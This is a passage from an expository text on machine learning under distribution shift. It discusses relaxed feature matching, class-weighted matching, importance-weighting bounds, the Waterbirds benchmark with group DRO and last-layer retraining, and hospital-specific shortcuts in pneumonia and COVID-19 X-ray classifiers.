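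This condition alone does not exclude the harmful interval map, which satisfies it for any β because it matches the features exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore replace covariate shift on the features with an assumption about the raw inputs. They assume that the target consists of connected clusters, each of which has a single label and overlaps with the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones.

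If the map is continuous and keeps the two source classes a fixed distance apart, zero source error then implies zero target error. The relaxed condition places every target feature in the region of one of the two source classes, with a gap between the regions. A continuous map cannot split a connected cluster across this gap, so the whole cluster falls in one region. That region is the correct one because it contains the part of the cluster that overlaps with the source. This argument does not apply to the two intervals, because they do not overlap.

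A more general version of the theorem tolerates exceptions:

err_T ≤ (1 + β) err_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

δ₁ is the share of the target where the features break the relaxed condition, and δ₂ is the share of the source outside the two well-separated classes. Both are observable. δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable connection to the source, and estimating it would require target labels. It takes over the role of λ, but for given values of the other constants it depends on the data and not on which features training happens to find.

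On artificial data with labels split 50:50 in the source and 10:90 in the target, source-only training reached 89% accuracy on the target and DANN 59%. The relaxed methods reached more than 99% when β was large enough, which here means at least 0.8, though one variant needed a considerably larger value. Wu and colleagues also trained on MNIST with equal proportions of all digits and tested on USPS, using six settings of relaxed matching:

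| Digits in the target | Source only | DANN | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6% to 81.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7% to 67.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3% to 82.0% |

Relaxed matching avoids most of the damage that DANN does when half of the digits are missing. The paper describes its performance as comparable to DANN's when no digits are missing, but this overstates its results from USPS to MNIST, where DANN reached 81.9% and the relaxed methods between 58.5% and 78.8%. A looser condition allows more wrong matches as well as more right ones, and the best β depends on target label proportions that the learner does not know.

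### Matching class by class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace covariate shift with *generalised label shift*. This is the assumption that within each class the features have the same distribution in source and target:

P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every label y.

Generalised label shift allows class proportions to change freely. The flipped interval map satisfies this condition, but the harmful map violates it because it puts label 1 in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. When the condition holds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the highest error rate in any single source class. This bound depends only on observable quantities, so the only uncertainty is whether the condition holds.

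A learner cannot match the classes directly without target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source example by how common its class is in the target relative to the source, and match the target features to this weighted source. They estimate the weights from the classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, and predicts "dog" for 30% of the target. If s is the share of dogs in the target, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.3, so s = 0.25. If the source is half cats and half dogs, dogs get weight 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and cats get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

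The estimate is circular, since it is correct only if the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on both distributions. This holds under generalised label shift but may fail if the features are bad. The algorithm updates features and weights in turn, and the theory does not guarantee that the weights converge to the true ones.

Matching the weighted features is also not sufficient. In the interval example, the labels have the same proportions in source and target, so all weights are 1 and the harmful map still matches the features. To exclude this map, the theory adds a clustering assumption: each class has its own region of the feature space, and that region is the same in source and target. For the intervals, this amounts to assuming that training has found the right map.

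The practical gains are nonetheless large when label proportions are the main problem. In 100 tasks built from MNIST and USPS with different subsets of digits, the weighted version of DANN beat the original every time, by 6.6 points on average. A further experiment separates the two changes that Tachet des Combes and colleagues made. On digits with uneven source proportions, they used the true weights and applied them to one loss at a time:

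| Version of DANN | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Weights in the label loss only | 84.5% |
| Weights in the domain loss only | 94.4% |
| Weights in both | 94.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the domain loss, which suggests that matching the wrong proportions had lowered accuracy. These figures are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training. Picking that point requires target labels, so a user without them should expect lower accuracy, especially from the original DANN, which gets worse after its peak.

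*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that when label proportions differ between source and target, it is impossible to match both the overall features and the features within each class, provided that no class's feature distribution is a linear combination of the others'. In the cats and dogs example, if each class has the same features in both domains, the source features are a 50:50 mixture of the two class distributions and the target features are a 75:25 mixture. These mixtures can be equal only if cats and dogs have identical features, in which case the classifier cannot tell them apart.

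### A defence of matching for domain generalisation

In domain generalisation there are no target inputs to match, so methods match the training environments with each other. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, defend this practice with a bound from information theory. They assume that all environments come from one distribution over environments and that the test environments are independent of the training environments. They then ask how likely it is that a classifier's error in the test environments exceeds its average error L over all possible environments by ε or more. For classification error, the answer is

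P(excess ≥ ε) ≤ √I(R; D) / (ε√2) + 2L\*/ε

I(R; D) is the mutual information between the representation R and the environment D, that is, how much information the features contain about which environment an example came from. Matching the features reduces this information. L\* is the lowest average error that any function of the representation can reach. Dong and colleagues interpret L\* as the level of label noise and conclude that matching helps when label noise is low.

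Low L\* thus takes the place of covariate shift, but L\* measures more than noise in the data. Suppose the two intervals are the only environments and are equally likely. A classifier's average error is then half the sum of its source and target errors, so 2L\* equals λ if H contains all functions of the representation. The harmful map makes I(R; D) zero and L\* equal to ½, even though no label is random. The bound becomes 1/ε, which is never below 1, so it guarantees nothing.

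The original Colored MNIST has the same problem. Colour alone and shape alone each have the same distribution in every environment, so I(R; D) is zero for either. If the two training environments and the test environment are equally likely, L\* is 0.25 for shape and 0.40 for colour. But a learner that estimates L\* from the training environments gets 0.25 for shape and 0.15 for colour, so it would prefer colour.

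Dong and colleagues do not claim that matching features is enough. They also analyse the gap between the error in the training environments and the average error L. To keep that gap small, the trained model should depend little on which environments it saw, so they propose also matching the gradients that the environments produce during training. On Colored MNIST, this adds a signal that feature matching lacks, because colour is more reliable in one training set than in the other, and a model that relies on it therefore receives different gradients from the two.

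## Waterbirds: reweighting the training data towards the test data

Matching methods change the features until source and target look alike. Importance weighting, Shimodaira's correction for covariate shift, leaves the inputs as they are and changes how much each training example counts. Each source example gets the weight

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

which is the probability of its input in the target divided by its probability in the source. The learner then minimises the weighted average loss.

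To see why this works, let ℓ(x) be a model's expected loss on input x. Averaged over the source, the weighted loss is

Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ P_T(x) · ℓ(x).

The source probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the target error. The weighted source error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target error, meaning it is right on average over many samples. This requires ℓ(x) to be the same in source and target, as it is when P(Y|X) is fixed. It also requires support overlap, because an input that never occurs in the source cannot receive a weight. Under these two conditions, the estimate needs no divergence term or λ, and it holds however limited the model class is.

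### The cost of large weights

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure this risk by the second moment of the weights, d₂ = E_S[w²]. For a finite class H, m source examples and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability 1 − δ every model in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ weighted source error + 2M·L/(3m) + √(2·d₂·L/m), where L = ln(|H|/δ).

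M is the largest weight. d₂ is 1 if source and target are identical, and grows as they differ more. It therefore also measures divergence, but it only determines how much data the learner needs. Both extra terms here shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, unlike the divergence term in the 2010 bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which stays the same. A common rule of thumb is that m weighted examples are about as useful as m/d₂ unweighted ones.

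Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that some error of this kind is unavoidable. If H contains a rule that is always wrong and m is large enough, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted error of some rule in H is off by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4m)).

With continuous inputs, d₂ can easily become huge or infinite. When source and target are bell curves with the same centre, d₂ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a two-dimensional simulation, Cortes and colleagues found that weighting worked when this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3 the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. In such cases a few extreme examples can carry most of the total weight.

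d₂ can also be large for two bell curves of equal width. If their centres are c standard deviations apart, d₂ is exp(c²), and the values for independent features multiply. Ten independent features that each shift by one standard deviation give a d₂ of about 22,000. Weighting photographs by the probability of their pixels is therefore impractical, and the weights in image studies usually depend on a few known attributes.

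### Weights on the coloured digits

The two-bit digits are simple enough that we can calculate the weights and errors exactly. With clean labels, shape and colour match in 85% of source images and 10% of target images. Matching images get a weight of 0.10/0.85 ≈ 0.12, and the others get 0.90/0.15 = 6. The colour rule is wrong on the 15% of source images with weight 6, so its weighted error is 0.15 × 6 = 0.90, which equals its true target error. The shape rule's weighted error is 0, which also equals its true target error.

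Here d₂ is 5.4, so the effective sample size is about 18% of the actual sample size. With 1,000 images, 16 rules and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms in the bound add up to 0.27, compared with 0.11 if source and target were the same. The bound for the shape rule is thus 0.27, compared with 0.75 from the 2010 bound, and it falls to 0.08 with 10,000 images. If colour agreed with the label in 99% of the source, d₂ would be 81 and the effective sample size only 1.2% of the actual one. If colour agreed with the label in all of the source, nine tenths of the target would have no counterpart there, and the weighted error of the colour rule would be 0.

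With noisy labels, shape and colour match in 67.5% of source images and 30% of target images, so matching images get a weight of about 0.44 and the others about 2.15. In the source, the colour rule is wrong on 5.6% of matching images and 34.6% of the others. Weighting changes how much each group counts but not its error rate, so the estimated target error is 0.30 × 0.056 + 0.70 × 0.346 ≈ 0.26.

| Labels | Rule | Weighted source error | True target error |
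|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Predict the colour | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clean | Predict the shape | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | Predict the colour | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Noisy | Predict the shape | 0.47 | 0.25 |

With noisy labels, the method still favours colour. The weights would not reveal the problem, because they are more moderate than with clean labels and the effective sample size is 61% of the actual sample size. The size of the weights indicates how noisy the estimate is, but not whether the covariate shift assumption holds.

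### One training set, two targets

Ben-David and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that weighting can turn a perfect model into a useless one even when there is no spurious feature. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H again contains the threshold rules, which assign label 1 to the left of the threshold and 0 to the right. In one version of their construction, the source is uniform over the whole interval, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform between 0.9 and 1.

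Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7. That rule is wrong only on the last tenth of the source, while always predicting 1 would be wrong on two tenths. Importance weighting gives a weight of 10 to source examples above 0.9 and zero to the rest. The examples with nonzero weight all have label 1, so weighted training produces the rule that always predicts 1.

In the paper's Example 7, every target input has label 1, so covariate shift holds. Example 8 has the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but every target input has label 0.

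| | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, weighted training | λ with the original source | λ with the weighted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 7 (target labels are 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Example 8 (target labels are 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Weighting reduces the divergence term from 0.9 to 0. In Example 8, it also raises λ from 0.1 to 1, much as the harmful map of the two intervals did. The weighted source then consists only of examples whose labels are wrong for the target.

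No algorithm can use the data to tell the two examples apart, so the learner has to decide in advance whether to trust the source labels above 0.9 as a guide to the target. The covariate shift assumption added nothing to the paper's general guarantees, but here weighting helps or harms depending on whether that assumption holds.

### The Waterbirds images

Waterbirds is the best-known test of these ideas on photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation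 and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

| Group | Training images | Share | Weight that makes the groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 |

Covariate shift roughly holds, for the same reason as with the clean digits. The species determines the label, and a new background does not change the species. All four groups occur in training, so there is also support overlap. The assumption is only approximate because some birds are hard to make out, and for those the background helps predict the label in the training set but not in the test set. But if a bird's appearance leaves less than 5% doubt about its label, the best prediction in the training set is still the label its appearance suggests, whatever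 the background.

Researchers usually measure a model's success by its *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Average accuracy hides errors on small groups, because a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about one percentage point on data like the training set.

### Weighting groups instead of images

The weights in the table depend on the label as well as the background, so they are not the importance weights defined above. They are correct under a different assumption, that images within each group have the same distribution in source and target and only the group sizes change. This assumption allows some kinds of conditional shift.

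Suppose, for example, that we group the noisy digits by label and colour and give the groups equal weight. Colour then agrees with the label half the time, so the colour rule has a weighted error of 0.50, while the shape rule still has 0.25. The method now selects the shape rule, which weighting by the image alone could not achieve. But someone has to know that colour is the spurious feature and record the colour of every training image.

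Equal weights also have a cost. For Waterbirds d₂ is about 7.3, so the 4,795 training images are worth about 650 equally weighted ones.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not guarantee equal errors, because some groups are harder to learn than others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) therefore minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over h: max over groups g of (average loss of h in group g).

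A model's error on any mixture of the four groups cannot exceed its error on the worst group. This bound has no divergence term and no λ, but it applies only when the groups are known and the target is a mixture of them.

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and one training step looks like this:

1. Draw a group at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Increase the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the example, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
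3. Update the model with the gradient for this example, multiplied by the group's weight.

Groups with high losses thus gain influence during training. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) give an example with two data points in which every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, although another model has a worst-case loss of 0.6.

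They compared the methods on Waterbirds using a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs. For each method, they tried several regularisation strengths and stopped training at the point where worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
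| Equal weight for each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The average accuracy here weights each group by its share of the training set, so it measures accuracy on the source distribution. It falls as worst-group accuracy rises, because the background helps predict the label on data like the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models.

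Group DRO still improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were imperfectly specified. In an experiment on celebrity photographs, where hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

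### Why the weights wear off

These results depend on regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings until the network classified every training image correctly, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and ordinary training reached 60.0%. On the celebrity photographs, both reached 41.1%. If a model's loss is almost zero on every training example, its weighted average loss and its worst-group loss are also almost zero, whatever the weights.

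Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already found this effect for importance weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weight of the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation left. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, and networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The first figure is for majority votes of nine networks, which makes it somewhat higher.)

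The clean two-bit digits show the mechanism. Ordinary training with the exponential loss leaves the colour weight at about 0.87 while the shape weight keeps growing. Importance weighting changes the share of matching images from 0.85 to 0.10, so the colour weight settles at about −1.10. But the shape weight still grows without limit, so both models end up following the shape alone. This happens because both approach the max-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how much each one counts in the loss. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extend this kind of analysis to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

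This is harmless for the two-bit digits, but with real images the max-margin classifier can depend heavily on the spurious feature, as in the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives a related explanation, using a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise individual examples. Memorising an example requires extra weight on its noise, and the max-margin classifier favours small weights.

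A model based on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, in which the correlation fails. A model based on the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples if that feature is noisier than the spurious one. Using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorisation when the minority is small enough. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 under these conditions, while a small model trained with weights has an error below 1/4. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, but in simulations the effect was clear at a ratio of nine to one.

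They also tested the idea on Waterbirds, by fitting weighted logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

Shimodaira's weights determine which training errors a model avoids when it cannot avoid them all. A network that makes no training errors has no such trade-off, but it can still misclassify new images. The weighted error is guaranteed to be unbiased only for a model chosen independently of the sample, so it is not a reliable estimate of test error for a network that has memorised the sample.

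### Regularisation, fewer images or a new last layer

One remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tried making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, and also tried stopping training after a single pass through the data.

| Setting | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
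| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation prevents the model from fitting every training image. In ordinary training, the resulting errors fall in the smallest groups, which lowers worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reduces these errors because it minimises the training loss of the worst group. Adding C/√n to the loss of each group of n images gives more weight to small groups, where the gap between training and test loss tends to be larger. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

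Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights restores part of the effect of importance weighting, as does batch normalisation (a rescaling of the network's internal signals), but dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. They object that with the penalty, the effect of the importance weights depends on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to the shift between source and target. Regularisation therefore does not ensure that the importance weights have the effect they should have in theory.

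Another remedy is to discard data until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, this means keeping 56 images per group, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that large models trained on such subsets did about as well on the worst group as the best small models trained on all the data with weights, or better. Removing majority examples changes which solution requires the least memorisation, whereas giving them less weight does not. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) confirmed this finding for fully trained networks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1% with equal subsets, 87.6% with equal weights and 87.1% with group DRO, and the differences were within the margin of error.

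A third remedy is possible because the network may already have learned what it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. On the grey background it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

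*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduces deep feature reweighting. This method keeps the trained network except for its last layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and fits a new last layer to a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

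These figures also bound λ for the learned features. The new last layer has a source error of about 5.8% and an error of at most about 7.1% on any mixture of the groups, so λ is at most their sum, about 0.13. Ordinary training had produced features with a small λ, but its last layer combined them badly. In the colour-only representation of the noisy digits, λ was 0.95, so no last layer could have had low error on both distributions.

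However, the held-out images come from the Waterbirds validation set, which has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set. The method therefore uses labelled target data, which learners in domain adaptation do not have, though it needs relatively little. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset contains about 530 images.

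The features may also depend heavily on the network's earlier training on general photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results without that training on several simpler datasets, but not when a simple digit was perfectly correlated with a much more complex picture of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

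### How much depends on tuning

Studies that all used a ResNet-50 report very different worst-group accuracies for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report 63.7%, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, and Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, report 85.5%. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage disappears when it is compared with the 85.5% result.

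But Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. So ordinary training with well-chosen settings also relies on knowledge of the spurious feature.

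The learning rate is probably one of the settings that matter. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates make networks rely less on spurious features, with Waterbirds among their test cases. They attribute this to the networks making confident errors on images that contradict the correlation, because these errors then strongly influence training.

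More recent comparisons have not established a best method. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.6% with ordinary training, 46.6% with reweighting and 73.8% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed worst-group accuracy more than any of these ways of training the whole network. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* finds that how the groups are balanced also makes a large difference, even if only the last layer is retrained. Removing, repeating and weighting images gave very different worst-group accuracies but nearly the same average accuracy.

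### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Balancing the data can also backfire if the labels come from another model. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker teacher model learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one, and a stronger student model trains on that larger dataset. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when the share of the minority group differs between the two datasets.

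They answer the question exactly for a linear regression model. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's labelled data, b the share in the unlabelled data and t the share in the test data. If teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data, the student's gain over the teacher is proportional to

k + D · [(t − a)² − (b − a)²].

Here k is the number of features in which the teacher encodes the group, and D measures how far apart the groups lie in those features, relative to their spread. The gain is largest when b = a, that is, when the unlabelled data have the same imbalance as the labelled data. With a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the student does worse than its teacher if D exceeds 12.5k.

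For a teacher trained on data with the Waterbirds imbalance, a is 0.05. If the test data are balanced, the bracket is about 0.20 when the unlabelled data have the same imbalance as the teacher's training data, and zero when they have been balanced to resemble the test data. Experiments with pairs of image models on Waterbirds and three other datasets showed the same tendency. As the unlabelled data became more balanced, the student's advantage shrank if the teacher was trained on imbalanced data and grew if the teacher was trained on balanced data.

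As in Example 8, moving the training inputs towards the target only helps if the labels there are right. A teacher trained on few images of waterbirds on land probably labels them badly, and balancing the data gives the student more of these labels.

Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, using only the examples it is most confident about and a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. The method needs no group labels, and on Waterbirds it improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% relative to the student's original accuracy. If the teacher's data are imbalanced and the unlabelled data are balanced, the confident examples tend to include fewer from the minority group, so selecting them partly undoes the balancing.

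## Pneumonia X-rays from several hospitals: the hospital as a spurious feature

In Waterbirds, the researchers chose how strongly the background predicted the bird. Medical images can contain such a correlation without anyone designing it, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and how their images look. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which system an X-ray came from.

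| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Test images assigned to the right system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not hide the hospital, because the network could also identify it from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

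### Performance inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech and colleagues then trained networks to detect pneumonia. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
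|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it does about as well as the model trained only on that hospital. Its advantage comes from ranking patients from different hospitals against each other. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, already gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

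This advantage disappears at Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the jointly trained model correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set, but only 23% at Indiana. It still had the highest AUC of the three models there, 0.815, so the second hospital's data may have helped despite the shortcut. However, Indiana has only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for that AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

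### Setting the correlation by hand

To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. All images were real, and 5% of each cohort had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column of the table, which follows from the rates, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

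| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, Mount Sinai and NIH | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did equally well inside and outside the training hospitals when those hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. When the rates differed, it did better at the training hospitals than at Indiana, and the difference was statistically significant in all four cohorts.

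The fall in performance at Indiana itself is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort in the first row (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. A shortcut that raised every Indiana score by the same amount would not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the fall is real, the network either learned less about lungs or gave higher scores to Indiana images that happened to look like those from the hospital with more pneumonia.

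### Why the same image gets a different label

Disease rate and image style both depend on the hospital, so the style helps predict the disease. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given the shadow are ten times the hospital's prior odds. The probability of pneumonia is then 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH, so a network that recognises the hospital is right to treat the same shadow differently at each.

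Suppose that a new hospital uses the same equipment as Mount Sinai but has a pneumonia rate of 1%. The correct probability of pneumonia given the shadow is then 9%, but the network still outputs 84%. P(Y|image) has changed by 0.75 for these images, and they contribute the same amount to the labelling disagreement term.

If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals but is less common at the new one, this is *label shift*: P(Y) changes while P(image|Y) stays the same. Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume instead that P(features|Y) stays the same. Label shift changes P(Y|image), so it is also a conditional shift in the sense used here, but it is easy to correct if both disease rates are known. Dividing the network's odds by about 51, the ratio between the two hospitals' prior odds, lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 84% to 9%.

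The hospitals may also label the same X-ray differently. The software that Zech and colleagues used for Mount Sinai marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or Indiana. P(image|Y) then changes too, because the positive cases at Mount Sinai include more doubtful ones. This is a conditional shift rather than a label shift, so adjusting for the disease rates does not correct it.

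The images alone cannot show whether Mount Sinai has more positive labels because its patients are sicker or because its labels are looser, since an X-ray with the shadow looks the same in either case. More unlabelled images help only if we already know how pneumonia looks on each hospital's equipment. A more direct test is to have the same radiologists label images from both hospitals. Zech and colleagues attribute the high rate at Mount Sinai to both causes. Most of the X-rays there came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

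The assumption of covariate shift between the actual hospitals is hard to refute, for the reason Ben-David gave. If the hospital can be identified from every image, one labelling function can fit all the hospitals. The assumption then provides no information about a new hospital.

### The lower bound for two hospitals

Matching methods would try to remove the hospital from the features. Suppose the source is Mount Sinai, the target is NIH, and the match is perfect. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the sum of source and target error then depends only on the two pneumonia rates, 34.2% and 1.2%. The squared Jensen–Shannon distance between them is 0.163, and the errors must add up to at least half of that, or 0.082. With Indiana as the target, the minimum is 0.084.

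The counting argument from the cats and dogs example gives a much higher minimum for λ with the matched features, 0.342 − 0.012 = 0.33. A model that always predicts "no pneumonia" has a joint error of 0.354, only 0.024 above that minimum. λ may be much smaller for the original images, because a model that can identify the hospital can apply a different threshold at each one.

Both minimums assume a single threshold, and neither limits the AUC. Suppose the matched features amount to one score with the same distribution at both hospitals. The pneumonia cases could be exactly the top 34.2% of scores at Mount Sinai and the top 1.2% at NIH. The AUC would then be 1 within each hospital, but any common threshold would have a joint error of at least 0.33. Separate thresholds would eliminate this error, but choosing them requires knowing each hospital's disease rate.

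In practice, gradient reversal leaves the features from different hospitals far from perfectly matched. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) applied it to X-rays from NIH and Stanford. A linear classifier could identify the hospital from the features with 98.9% accuracy before gradient reversal and 85.0% after it, where guessing would give 50%.

### COVID-19 and an almost perfect correlation

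Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models on two datasets. The first combined the NIH collection with 408 images from scientific publications and websites, which supplied all the positive cases. In the second, all the images came from the same region of Spain, but the negative ones came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several.

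DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the second dataset. A network trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources and 0.70 on images from other sources, so collecting both kinds of image in one region did not prevent the drop.

They also checked whether the meaning of the label had changed. Published images are likely to show signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

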